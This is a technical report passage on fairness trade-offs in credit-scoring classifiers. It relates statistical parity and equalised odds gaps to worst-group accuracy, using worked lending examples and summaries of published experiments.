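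At a parity gap of 3.2 points, the theorem requires the two errors to add up to at least 16.5 points. They added up to 29.5, so the theorem wasn't what prevented lower errors. This result comes from only one data set and one type of network, but it suggests that a moderately accurate model's parity gap can shrink considerably with little loss of accuracy for its worst-served group.

### When both groups have the same error rates

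The limits so far leave a wide range of possible parity gaps. Under exact equalised odds, a single formula gives the gap. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the selection rate is $\text{FPR} + p_g(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$, and subtracting one group's from the other's leaves

$$\text{SP gap} = |p_A - p_B| \times |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|$$

Matsui Smola and Smola give this identity in one of their proofs. The difference between the two rates measures how well the lender tells good borrowers from bad ones. It is 0 for a lender who approves people at random and 1 for a lender who makes no mistakes. So once equalised odds holds, a lender who gets better at telling good borrowers from bad ones has a larger parity gap. Under equalised odds, the gap can't exceed the base-rate difference, as Zhao and colleagues also prove. A lender whose gap starts out larger than that difference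 will therefore always narrow it by achieving equalised odds.

The product can be zero only if the base rates are equal or the decisions are random, with the true positive rate equal to the false positive rate (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*). *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) had already stated the conflict for average scores. It left out the second exception, although giving everyone the same score satisfies parity and equalises the groups' average scores among people with the same true label, whatever the base rates.

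Bargh and colleagues also explain the conflict with a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with the share of applicants the lender approves fixed at, say, 35%. To keep that share in a group with a base rate of 50%, the lender must give up one point of true positive rate for each extra point of false positive rate. In a group with a base rate of 20%, the lender must give up four points, because there are four defaulters for every good borrower. The two groups' options therefore form straight lines with different slopes, which cross only where both rates are 35%, the same result as approving 35% of applicants by lottery.

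What if the odds are only roughly equal? The difference in selection rates splits into three parts:

$$\text{Sel}_A - \text{Sel}_B = p_A(\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B) + (1-p_A)(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B) + (p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR}_B - \text{FPR}_B)$$

The first two parts are a weighted average of the differences in true and false positive rates, so together they can't exceed the odds gap. The third part comes from the base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola use this to prove that, in each group $g$,

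$$\text{SP gap} + \text{EO gap} \ge |p_A - p_B| \times |\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g|$$

A lender can therefore shrink one gap by letting the other grow, but if both gaps are small, it can't tell good borrowers from bad ones well in either group.

Matsui Smola and Smola compared several methods against this bound on Adult, COMPAS and the California records. Models that learn features meant to hide group membership mostly had larger gaps than the bound requires. Choosing thresholds at random for each group, with optimised probabilities, gave results close to the bound. They also found that, across ten random splits of each of three data sets, the harder-to-predict group's best $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ under exact equalised odds always equalled the best that any threshold rule on the same scores could achieve for that group. This happens when the easier group's ROC curve passes above the harder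 group's best point, so the lender can lower the easier group's rates to match.

But $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose the base rates are 20% and 10%, and both groups have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%. Worst-group accuracy is 76% and the parity gap is 4 points. If the lender now refuses everyone, worst-group accuracy rises to 80% and the parity gap falls to zero. The rule that a better model has a wider parity gap holds when the model gets better at distinguishing positives from negatives, but when positives are rare, accuracy can rise without that improvement.

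### Four models for the same applicants

The table uses an invented example to show how these results combine. The groups again have base rates of 50% and 20%. Each pair of rates gives the true positive rate first, then the false positive rate.

| | Rates in A | Rates in B | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-cell accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 18 points |
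| Model 1 | 85%, 15% | 50%, 5% | 85% | 50% | 35 points | 36 points |
| Model 2 | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 24 points |
| Refuse everyone | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |

Model 1 raises worst-group accuracy by five points but makes both gaps much wider. Of every 100 applicants from group B, 20 would repay and 80 would default. The starting model approves 16 good borrowers and 16 defaulters, so it makes 20 mistakes: 4 wrong refusals and 16 wrong approvals. Model 1 approves only 10 good borrowers and 4 defaulters. It makes 14 mistakes, which raises group B's accuracy from 80% to 86%. But it refuses half of the group's good borrowers, so worst-cell accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

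Model 2 improves every cell and keeps the odds gap at zero, but the parity gap still grows from 18 points to 24. The identity for equal error rates gives these gaps as 30 × 0.6 = 18 and 30 × 0.8 = 24. Both models approve half of group A, so the whole change comes from group B, where approvals fall from 32 to 26 per 100 applicants because two more good borrowers and eight fewer defaulters get loans. Someone looking only at approval rates would see group B's fall from 64% of group A's to 52%, but not that more of its good borrowers now get loans.

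In this example, as long as equalised odds holds, each extra point of accuracy in group A adds 0.6 points to the parity gap. Refusing everyone closes both gaps here too, but it gives the lowest worst-group accuracy in the table.

The effect on the two gaps depends on which model a lender replaces, as well as on how much worst-group accuracy rises. A lender who switches from Model 1 to Model 2 raises worst-group accuracy from 85% to 90%, closes an odds gap of 35 points and cuts the parity gap from 36 points to 24. A lender who switches from the starting model to Model 2 widens the parity gap. Two researchers could therefore report opposite effects on parity even if their training produced the same model.

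The remaining combination, in which parity improves and equalised odds gets worse, appears in an invented mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. At one setting, the bank's classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, so its accuracy is 70% in both, and it selects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. At another setting, the true positive rates stay at 70%, but the false positive rate drops to 10% for experienced workers and only to about 26% for young ones. The bank now selects 30% of each group, so the parity gap is zero. The paper's counts imply that accuracy rises to 83% for experienced workers and 74% for young ones. Worst-group accuracy therefore improves by four points, but the equalised odds gap grows from zero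 to about 16 points because the false positive rates now differ.

### Why a gain in worst-group AUC settles neither gap

All of these limits require an accuracy or error rate at the threshold the lender uses. Many studies of max-min fairness, including that of Lahoti and colleagues, instead report the lowest AUC of any group, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Suppose the scores in both groups follow the same ROC curve, made of straight lines that join these pairs of false and true positive rates: (0%, 0%), (5%, 50%), (20%, 80%), (50%, 95%) and (100%, 100%). The area under it is 0.86. The lender never retrains the model and only moves the thresholds. With base rates of 50% and 20%, four of the possible outcomes are:

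| Thresholds | Rates in A (TPR, FPR) | Rates in B (TPR, FPR) | Worst-group AUC | Worst-group accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium for both | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | 0.86 | 80% | 0 points | 18 points |
| Strict for both | 50%, 5% | 50%, 5% | 0.86 | 72.5% | 0 points | 13.5 points |
| Medium for A, strict for B | 80%, 20% | 50%, 5% | 0.86 | 80% | 30 points | 36 points |
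| Medium for A, lenient for B | 80%, 20% | 90%, 40% | 0.86 | 66% | 20 points | 0 points |

Worst-group AUC is the same in every row. The first and third rows also have the same worst-group accuracy, yet one satisfies equalised odds and the other has an odds gap of 30 points. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the same choice with a single curve that both groups share. If the lender uses one point on the curve for both groups, equalised odds holds but parity fails. If the lender picks a separate point for each group to equalise approval rates, parity holds but the group with the lower base rate gets higher true and false positive rates.

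Equal AUCs don't guarantee that the groups have similar error rates either. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, give an example in which people who default have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Good borrowers in one group never score below 0.5 and are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1. In the other group, most good borrowers score above 0.8 but some score very low. The AUCs are equal, yet at low false positive rates the true positive rates are far apart. Two ROC curves with the same area have to meet somewhere between their ends, but that could be at a threshold no bank would use. Vogel and colleagues point out that a bank usually cares about thresholds with few defaults, and may not know which one it will use when it chooses a scoring model. They therefore propose constraining the curves at specific points instead of the area under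 them.

A common threshold doesn't remove the problem either, even with a perfect AUC. Suppose that in group A everyone who would repay scores above 0.6 and everyone who would default scores below it, while in group B the dividing line is 0.4. The AUC is 1 in each group because every good borrower outranks every bad one. But a lender who uses a threshold of 0.6 for everyone will refuse the good borrowers in group B who score between 0.4 and 0.6. If half of group B's good borrowers score in that range, the odds gap is 50 percentage points.

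Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, write the parity gap directly as a function of a common threshold $t$. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the densities of the two groups' scores, which range from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{SP gap}(t) = \left|\int_t^1 \big(f_A(s) - f_B(s)\big)\,ds\right|$$

The parity gap is zero whenever the two groups have the same share of scores above $t$, even if the scores are distributed differently on either side of it, so the gap can reappear when the threshold moves. Chen and Wu show that if the groups' score densities never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ times the smaller of $t$ and $1-t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this allows a parity gap of 25 points at a threshold of 0.5 but only 5 points at 0.9. They derive a similar limit for equalised odds by comparing the groups' score distributions within each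 true label, although they average the two differences in rates instead of taking the larger one. Either gap stays at zero as the threshold moves only if the relevant distributions match, which worst-group AUC doesn't measure.

A higher AUC can still help a lender who intends to equalise the odds afterwards. Model 2's rates of 90% and 10% lie above the ROC curve in this example, so no choice of thresholds could produce them from the existing scores. The lender would first need better scores in both groups, with an AUC of at least 0.90 if the new ROC curves are concave, as they usually are. The lender would then have to set thresholds that give both groups those rates.

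## What the best possible model looks like under each goal

The limits above hold for every classifier. But a lender who trains for one goal is aiming for the best classifier for that goal, and the best classifiers for some goals have much smaller gaps than those for others.

An invented example makes them easy to compare. The lender's information sorts applicants into three bands. In both groups, 80% of applicants in the top band would repay, 40% in the middle band and 10% in the bottom band. The groups are equally large but spread differently across the bands:

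| Per 100 applicants | Top band | Middle band | Bottom band | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 54% |
| Group B | 10 | 30 | 60 | 26% |

The lender makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means everyone in the top band. Per 100 applicants in group A, 10 get a loan and default, and 14 who would have repaid get no loan, so the error rate is 24%. In group B, 2 get a loan and default, and 18 who would have repaid get no loan, so the error rate is 20%. No other rule based on band and group makes fewer mistakes in either group, so the highest possible worst-group accuracy is 76%.

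### Lowest worst-group error and equal error

Many fairness methods try to give all groups the same error rate. Diana and colleagues argue that every group does at least as well under the minimax model. If a model has the same error $e$ in every group, the minimax model's highest group error can't, by definition, exceed $e$. In the three-band example, a model with equal errors must have an error of at least 24% in both groups, which means at least four more mistakes per 100 applicants in group B.

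Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, call this kind of increase "unnecessary harm". They consider only Pareto-efficient classifiers, meaning that no other available classifier is better for one group and at least as good for the rest. If one of these has equal errors across groups, it is also the minimax classifier, so equality does no unnecessary harm. Otherwise, a lender can equalise errors only by raising the error of the better-served groups above its level under the minimax classifier. They leave policymakers to decide whether to do so. They also assume that discrimination hasn't affected the labels, which is doubtful for data such as arrest records.

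With two groups and randomised decisions allowed, equality requires such harm when the minimax model's errors differ, because the worse-served group must then already have the lowest error it can get. Otherwise, the lender could reduce the highest error by using that group's best model for a small random share of decisions. Martinez and colleagues note that among Pareto-efficient classifiers for two groups, the one with the smallest error gap is also the minimax one. This can fail with three groups. Errors of 20%, 22% and 32% have a smaller range than errors of 10%, 28% and 30%, but a higher maximum.

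Diana and colleagues tested the two goals on COMPAS, protecting groups defined by race and by sex at the same time and using the same type of linear classifier for both goals. The minimax model's group errors ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. The equal-error model had errors of 38% to 39% in every group, so even the worst-served group's error rose by about six points. Raising every group's error to 32.5% would also have produced equality, without harming the worst-served group. Diana and colleagues explain that the method found equal errors only by making the model worse for everyone. These are errors on the training data, so they show how well each method met its goal, not how the models would do on new cases. Equality did less harm in a second comparison, which predicted hourly bike rentals and treated the seasons as groups. Errors in winter and autumn rose to the worst season's level,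 and the other seasons' errors didn't change.

Equal error rates, however, do not guarantee equalised odds. In the three-band example, the most accurate rule has an odds gap of 43 points, because 74% of group A's good borrowers get a loan but only 31% of group B's. The lender could raise group B's error to 24%, the same as group A's, by approving 20 of the 30 applicants in group B's middle band. Group B's true positive rate would then rise to 62%, and the odds gap would fall to 13 points. Refusing two thirds of group B's top band instead would also raise its error to 24%, but its true positive rate would fall to 10% and the odds gap would grow to 64 points. Both changes harm group B equally when measured by error rate, although the first doubles its good borrowers' chance of a loan.

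The argument for minimax is also weaker when the alternative model satisfies equalised odds. That model can have error rates of, say, 22% and 15% in two groups, while the minimax model has 20% in both. The minimax model's highest group error is never above the other model's, but some groups might have lower error under equalised odds.

### Where each rule draws the line

The most accurate rule approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, whatever their group. Statistical parity usually requires different cutoffs. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, give the most accurate rule whose parity gap stays within a chosen limit. If group A has the higher selection rate, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the groups' shares of the population, the cutoffs are

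$$T_A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2s_A}, \qquad T_B = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{k}{2s_B}$$

where $k$ is just large enough to bring the gap within the limit. With groups of equal size and $k = 0.1$, the cutoffs are the same 60% and 40% as in the example of the reductions approach. If group B is only a tenth of the population, $k = 0.05$ gives cutoffs of about 53% and 25%. The smaller group's cutoff moves further because changing its selection rate by one point affects fewer people and so causes fewer mistakes.

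Narrowing the parity gap can reduce overall accuracy only slightly. On Adult, Zeng and colleagues reduced the gap from 13.5 points to 0.8, and accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.1%. They don't report accuracy by group, so we can't tell from this how the worst-served group fared.

The "Rawls classifier" of *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* minimises the highest error over cells. It approves an applicant with features $x$ when

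$$\sum_g c_{1g}\,u_{1g}(x) \;\ge\; \sum_g c_{0g}\,u_{0g}(x), \qquad u_{yg}(x) = \frac{\Pr(\text{label } y,\ \text{group } g \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{label } y,\ \text{group } g)}$$

The ratio $u_{yg}(x)$ is above 1 when people with features $x$ are more likely than average to belong to that cell. The weights $c$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and are positive only for cells with the highest error. The rule therefore approves people who resemble the worst-served good borrowers more than they resemble the worst-served defaulters. The paper describes this as one threshold applied to everyone's "ideal score", in the spirit of fair equality of opportunity. A lender can only approximate this score, because calculating it exactly would require knowing the full distribution of the data.

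But one threshold on this score can mean several thresholds on the chance of repayment. If the features include the applicant's group, all the terms for other groups are zero. Rearranging the rest, with $p_g$ as the base rate, gives a separate cutoff for each group:

$$T_g = \frac{c_{0g}/(1-p_g)}{c_{1g}/p_g + c_{0g}/(1-p_g)}$$

If a group's two weights are equal, its cutoff is its base rate. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the lender would approve applicants from the second group who have only a 20% chance of repaying. Like the parity rule, this makes it easier for people in the group with the lower base rate to get a loan. A lender who maximises worst-group accuracy, and can maximise each group's accuracy separately, has no reason to move either cutoff from 50%.

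The table gives the best rule for each goal in the three-band example. The lender may approve part of a band at random and, except in the second row, may use the applicant's group.

| Goal | Accuracy in A, B | Worst-cell accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-group accuracy | 76.0%, 80.0% | 30.8% | 43.3 points | 40.0 points |
| Highest worst-cell accuracy, group unknown | 72.7%, 76.7% | 56.5% | 30.0 points | 40.0 points |
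| Highest worst-cell accuracy, group known | 75.6%, 74.3% | 74.3% | 1.3 points | 13.7 points |
| Highest accuracy under equalised odds | 75.1%, 74.0% | 73.0% | 0 points | 14.0 points |
| Highest accuracy under statistical parity | 70.0%, 74.0% | 59.3% | 17.7 points | 0 points |

The rule with the highest worst-group accuracy has the largest odds gap in the table and ties for the largest parity gap. Switching to the third rule lowers worst-group accuracy by only 1.7 points, but nearly closes the odds gap and cuts the parity gap by about two thirds. In this example, training for the worst cell leaves both gaps much smaller than training for the worst group does.

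The second row is a warning that this depends on what the lender knows. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* proves that, unless the best rule approves or refuses everyone, at least one cell of people with positive labels and one cell of people with negative labels tie for the highest error. If good borrowers alone had the highest error, the lender could reduce it by approving a few more people. But the tied cells can belong to different groups. When the lender doesn't know the group, group A's defaulters tie with group B's good borrowers, and further approvals would help one cell at the expense of the other. The odds gap is still 30 points. When the lender knows the group, the tie is between group B's own two cells, and the lender can set group A's cutoff separately. (That leaves some freedom in group A, and the table uses the rule that also makes A's worst cell as accurate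 as possible.)

### When ordinary training is already best for the worst group

In the three-band example, a lender could find the rule in the first row with ordinary training. Minimax training can improve on this only if one group's error can fall at the expense of another's. Martinez and colleagues derive the best predictor for a given weighting of the groups, assuming unlimited data, a fully flexible model and one of two standard losses. At features $x$, it predicts a positive label with probability

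$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_g \mu_g\, p(x \mid g)\, \Pr(Y=1 \mid x, g)}{\sum_g \mu_g\, p(x \mid g)}$$

where $\mu_g$ is the weight on group $g$ and $p(x \mid g)$ measures how common these features are in it. Suppose certain features are equally common in both groups, but 70% of the people in group A who have them would repay, compared with 40% in group B. With equal weights, the prediction is 55% and the lender approves everyone who has these features. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the prediction is 46% and the lender refuses them all. Changing the weights therefore helps one group and hurts the other.

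The conflict disappears if people with the same features are equally likely to repay whatever their group, as in the three bands. It also disappears if the features reveal the group, because the model can then make a separate prediction for each group.

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, turn the second case into a theorem about a fixed set of training data. It has two conditions. The available models must include one that identifies each group's members from their features. And if $f$, $g$ and $h$ are available models, then so must be the combination

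$$h(x)f(x) + (1-h(x))\,g(x)$$

which lets $h$ decide whether to use $f$ or $g$ for each person. Decision trees of unlimited depth satisfy this, since the first branch can split people by group.

Under these conditions, ordinary training gives every group the lowest loss that any available model could give it. If another available model had a lower loss for some group, using that model for the group and the original model for everyone else would lower the average loss. Ordinary training already minimises the average loss, so no such model exists. Minimax training therefore can't lower the worst-served group's loss any further.

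Singh and colleagues compared ordinary training with the minimax method of Diana and colleagues on 36 tabular data sets, using five types of model and including the group among the features. For all five types, statistical tests on held-out data ruled out ordinary training having worst-group accuracy a percentage point or more lower on average, though differences on individual data sets could be larger. Flexibility mattered, in line with the theorem. On training data, the tests supported equivalence within one point for decision trees with four or eight levels but not for trees with two. Minimax training of neural networks sometimes did much worse than ordinary training, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation.

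A bank that records its customers' sex and uses large decision trees comes close to meeting the conditions, though it may not be allowed to use sex in lending decisions. A lender with no data on race meets them only if other features reveal race, and on COMPAS the linear model of Lahoti and colleagues predicted race correctly only 61% of the time. A weaker version of the theorem covers partial information. If some model can pick out 70% of a group without including anyone else, ordinary training does as well as the group's own best model on that 70%.

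Cells are different, because identifying a person's cell from their features would require knowing the true label. A large neural network can memorise the cells in its training data, and therefore the labels, but the theorem guarantees nothing about new photographs. This is consistent with the CelebA result described earlier, where heavily regularised group DRO more than doubled the worst-cell accuracy of ordinary training.

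For a lender who meets the conditions, minimax training over groups doesn't raise worst-group accuracy, so no such gain can narrow either gap. It might still change the gaps, because models that are equally good for the worst group can treat the other groups differently. To narrow the gaps reliably, the lender has to collect better information, train for cells or change the cutoffs. Ordinary training helps with changing the cutoffs. Singh and colleagues show that, under the same conditions and with a suitable loss, it produces scores that are calibrated in every group. For example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have a positive label. The lender can then set a separate cutoff for each group to meet statistical parity or equalise false positive rates.

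### Equalised odds as stability

Research on robustness, which asks how well a model performs on populations unlike its training data, gives another connection. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that equalised odds is equivalent to a form of stability. Suppose the groups' shares among good borrowers and among defaulters can change, while the overall base rate stays fixed and each cell keeps the same mix of features. If group B makes up a share $s$ of the good borrowers, the overall true positive rate is

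$$\text{TPR}(s) = \text{TPR}_A + s\,(\text{TPR}_B - \text{TPR}_A)$$

When the mix of groups changes, the overall true positive rate stays constant only if the two groups' rates are equal, and it can change by at most the difference between them. The same is true of the false positive rate. The lender in the report's opening example has true positive rates of 90% for group A and 60% for group B, and a third of its good borrowers are in group B, so the overall rate is 80%. If group B's share of good borrowers rose to 60%, the overall rate would fall to 72%.

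Statistical parity corresponds to a different kind of stability. It holds if and only if the overall selection rate stays constant when the groups' shares of all applicants change and nothing changes within a group. Overall accuracy can also change with those shares. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest it can go, while the gaps measure how far certain rates could move.

The assumption about features is hard to meet. Suppose the lender expands into a new region with more applicants from group B. The result applies only if good borrowers from group B there have the same mix of jobs, incomes and debts as those in the old region. Taturyan and colleagues trained income classifiers on Californian census records and tested them in 11 other states, where the groups' shares differ. If the assumption held, a line fitted through the states' true positive rates would have a slope equal to the gap between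 groups. For ordinary training, the average gap was 8.1 points and the slope only 2.5. For the reductions approach, which trains classifiers to equalise true positive rates, the gap was 3.6 points but the slope was 12.4. A small gap didn't make the overall rate stable, so the states must have differed in more than their group make-up.

*Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) considers the same kind of change but looks at the model's average loss. A model is risk-invariant if that loss stays the same however the groups are distributed within each label. Equalised odds, applied to the full distribution of scores, guarantees this. It gives both groups the same average loss among people with the same label, so changing the groups' shares within a label doesn't change the overall average. When the loss simply counts mistakes, risk invariance and equalised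 odds are equivalent.

This still doesn't connect equalised odds to doing well in the worst case, since a model could be equally bad everywhere. Over all such changes, the highest possible error is

$$\Pr(Y=1)\,\max_g \text{FNR}_g + \Pr(Y=0)\,\max_g \text{FPR}_g$$

In the opening example, the error would be 29%, rather than the actual 16.5%, if all the good borrowers were in group B and all the defaulters in group A. Lowering this hypothetical error doesn't generally require equal rates.

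Makar and D'Amour identify a setting in which the best model has equal rates. In anti-causal prediction, the label and the protected attribute produce the input, as when pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray. The attribute and label may be correlated, but neither causes the other. They also assume that the label affects the input only through certain features, that the model can recover these features from the input, and that the features don't depend on the attribute once the label is known. The best risk-invariant model then uses only those features, so it satisfies equalised odds. They cite a related proof by Veitch and colleagues that the best model in this setting has the lowest worst-case loss. Here, unlike in the general case, training for the worst case and training for equalised odds lead to the same model.

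That model still violates statistical parity whenever base rates differ, as does any informative model that satisfies equalised odds.

The assumptions are plausible for pneumonia, because the disease causes the signs on the X-ray and those signs look similar in men and women. Makar and D'Amour give two cases in which the assumptions fail. Heart conditions look different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so the relevant features depend on age, the protected attribute. And when a model predicts heart disease from environmental risks, the inputs help cause the disease instead of resulting from it. Lending is closer to the second case, because income and debts affect whether someone repays. So a lender has little reason, based on this result, to expect the two goals to coincide.

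To test the theory, Makar and D'Amour selected X-rays so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Since 30% of patients had pneumonia, the base rates were about 79% for women and 5% for men. An ordinary network used sex as a clue and had the highest AUC on similar data, but its AUC fell quickly when the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. Models with a more stable loss tended to have a smaller odds gap, measured in average scores, but not a smaller parity gap. The most stable model was trained by reweighting the data to remove the link between sex and pneumonia, then penalising differences between the sexes' internal features. It even had a smaller odds gap than a model with a direct penalty for violating equalised odds. The direct penalty compares the sexes separately within each label, which leaves few examples for each comparison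 in a training batch of 64.

### What balancing the data achieves

Joint balancing is a common remedy that reweights or resamples the data so that the attribute and label are unrelated. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which the best model for the balanced data is risk-invariant and remains the best after any change in how the attribute is distributed within each label. The conditions concern the part of the input that has a causal connection to the label but not to the attribute, such as the animal in wildlife photographs where the attribute is the background. In the balanced data, this part must be independent of the attribute once the label is known, and nothing else in the input may add information about the label.

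These conditions usually hold in anti-causal tasks where the attribute and label are only accidentally correlated. Schrouff and colleagues tested this case and several where the conditions fail. One task was to predict whether a handwritten digit is small or large, with the colour of added noise as the attribute. Another was to predict whether readers found a product review helpful, with an artificial change to common words as the attribute. A third was to predict hair colour in CelebA photographs. The test data were balanced in every case.

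| Task and training | Accuracy | Worst-cell accuracy | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour correlated with label | 71.7% | 38.0% | 53.9 points |
| Digits, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% | 1.8 points |
| Digits, balanced, with another misleading mark | 64.7% | 55.5% | 9.4 points |
| Digits, balanced, colour set by label and attribute together | 67.2% | 0.0% | 55.4 points |
| Reviews, equal numbers of each label | 55.8% | 9.2% | 54.2 points |
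| Reviews, balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% | 6.0 points |
| Photographs, original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 24.3 points |
| Photographs, balanced | 83.9% | 67.4% | 12.5 points |
| Photographs, original data with an odds penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.1 points |

(The paper calls the third column worst-group accuracy, but the figures only make sense for cells. A model that was wrong on every image of one colour couldn't be right 67.2% of the time.)

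Balancing works well for the digits when the conditions hold. It fails completely when the colour depends on the label and attribute together, because the colour still carries information about the label after balancing. The reviews break the conditions differently, because a review's text influences whether readers find the review helpful. Balancing still narrowed the odds gap and raised worst-cell accuracy on the reviews, but it didn't produce an accurate model.

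Balancing can also give a misleading impression of parity. Groups in balanced data have equal base rates, so a model that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies statistical parity. When the lender uses the model on real applicants, whose base rates differ, the parity gap returns.

On the photographs, balancing improved both worst-cell accuracy and the odds gap, though neither came close to its ideal value. The penalty nearly eliminated the odds gap but reduced worst-cell accuracy to less than half of what ordinary training achieved on the same data. Because the gap was so small, the model must have been wrong about 85% of the time for both men and women with one of the two hair colours.

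## Experiments that train for the worst group and then measure the gaps

In theory, training for the worst group can narrow either gap, widen it or leave it unchanged, so it takes experiments to find out what usually happens. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that targeting the worst case "does not necessarily improve parity", citing Chai, Jang and Wang (2022), *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation*. They also write that it can improve equalised odds, citing the same paper and the one in which Lahoti and colleagues introduced ARL.

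Neither paper can show that the two kinds of measure move together, because neither reports both for a worst-group method. Chai and colleagues report the two gaps but no group's accuracy. Lahoti and colleagues report each group's AUC, but neither their paper nor its supplement gives either gap for ARL.

Studies in this field often don't report both a worst-group score and a parity or odds gap. The survey's table of methods lists seven under Rawlsian fairness, and none of them has both among its measures. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness*, by Wang and colleagues, a different team, calls it "typically not meaningful" to test such models on other group measures, because researchers choose the measure of utility in advance. That is reasonable when comparing methods for a fixed goal, but it doesn't help a bank whose regulator has chosen a different measure.

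### The gaps after worst-case training

Chai and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods that need no group labels, ARL and the DRO method of Hashimoto and colleagues. They used two tabular data sets, COMPAS and a rebuilt version of the Adult income data, and two tasks on CelebA photographs, predicting whether a face is labelled attractive and predicting the person's sex. They used two protected attributes for each tabular data set and one for each photograph task, which gives six settings. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Their "disparate impact" is statistical parity. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for ordinary training, DRO and ARL, in that order.

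| Task and protected attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 64.1, 62.7, 63.2 | 23.3, 21.4, 21.4 | 38.3, 30.4, 29.5 |
| COMPAS, sex | 64.1, 62.7, 63.2 | 19.2, 19.6, 18.9 | 20.3, 18.8, 19.1 |
| Income, race | 85.4, 82.6, 83.4 | 12.3, 12.3, 12.3 | 14.4, 13.7, 14.0 |
| Income, sex | 85.4, 82.6, 83.4 | 17.6, 17.2, 16.6 | 18.8, 17.6, 16.5 |
| Attractiveness, sex | 81.7, 76.6, 77.1 | 18.6, 17.3, 17.2 | 26.4, 23.3, 21.4 |
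| Sex in photographs, age | 90.4, 74.5, 84.3 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.2 | 17.3, 16.5, 15.5 |

The odds gap fell in all twelve comparisons with ordinary training. This is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because the same COMPAS models supply the figures for both race and sex, as do the income models. In nine of the comparisons, the fall is also small enough that the reported ranges (the average plus or minus the spread over the five runs) overlap. The exceptions are both methods on COMPAS by race and ARL on attractiveness.

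The parity gap fell in nine comparisons, by at most 1.9 points, and rose in three, by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.45 points. The ranges overlap in every comparison. So the paper supports the survey's first claim, in the sense that worst-case training did little to reduce the parity gap.

Chai and colleagues conclude that neither method notably improved fairness, and suggest that the max-min goal may be too strict. Their conclusion seems right for statistical parity, but it understates the equalised odds result on COMPAS, where the gap between races shrank by more than a fifth.

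The worst-served group may not have gained anything. Overall accuracy fell in every setting, and worst-group accuracy can't exceed overall accuracy. When predicting sex from photographs, DRO reduced overall accuracy from 90.4% to 74.5%, so its accuracy for the worst-served age group was at most 74.5%. Unless the ordinary network was already that inaccurate for one age group, DRO lowered worst-group accuracy while narrowing the odds gap by 0.9 points.

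The largest improvements in the paper came from Chai and colleagues' own method. They train a large "teacher" network until it overfits, then train the smaller network on labels that mix the true labels with the teacher's predictions. Suppose an example's true label is 1, the teacher predicts 0.8 and the two are mixed equally, so the new label is 0.9. If the small network gives a positive label a probability of 60%, the new label raises its loss from 0.51 to 0.55. If it gives 30%, the loss falls from 1.20 to 1.12. Chai and colleagues treat these changes in loss as changes in weight, so that training gives more weight to examples the network gets right by a narrow margin and less to those it gets wrong.

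That is roughly the opposite of DRO, which gives the most weight to the highest losses. Yet the method cut the odds gap on COMPAS by race from 38.3 points to about 21, and on attractiveness from 26.4 to about 11. The parity gap fell in all six settings, by between 1.7 and 4.4 points, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The survey lists this method under Rawlsian fairness, so its second claim may be partly based on these figures. If so, part of the evidence for that claim comes from a method its inventors offer as an alternative to max-min training.

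### Whether the worst group gained

Lahoti and colleagues measured worst-group performance, but only by AUC. They took the lowest AUC among eight overlapping groups (men, women, Black people, white people and the four combinations of race and sex) and averaged it over ten runs. They tuned DRO once as its inventors recommend and once for the best overall AUC.

| Worst-group AUC | Ordinary | DRO, original tuning | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
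|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

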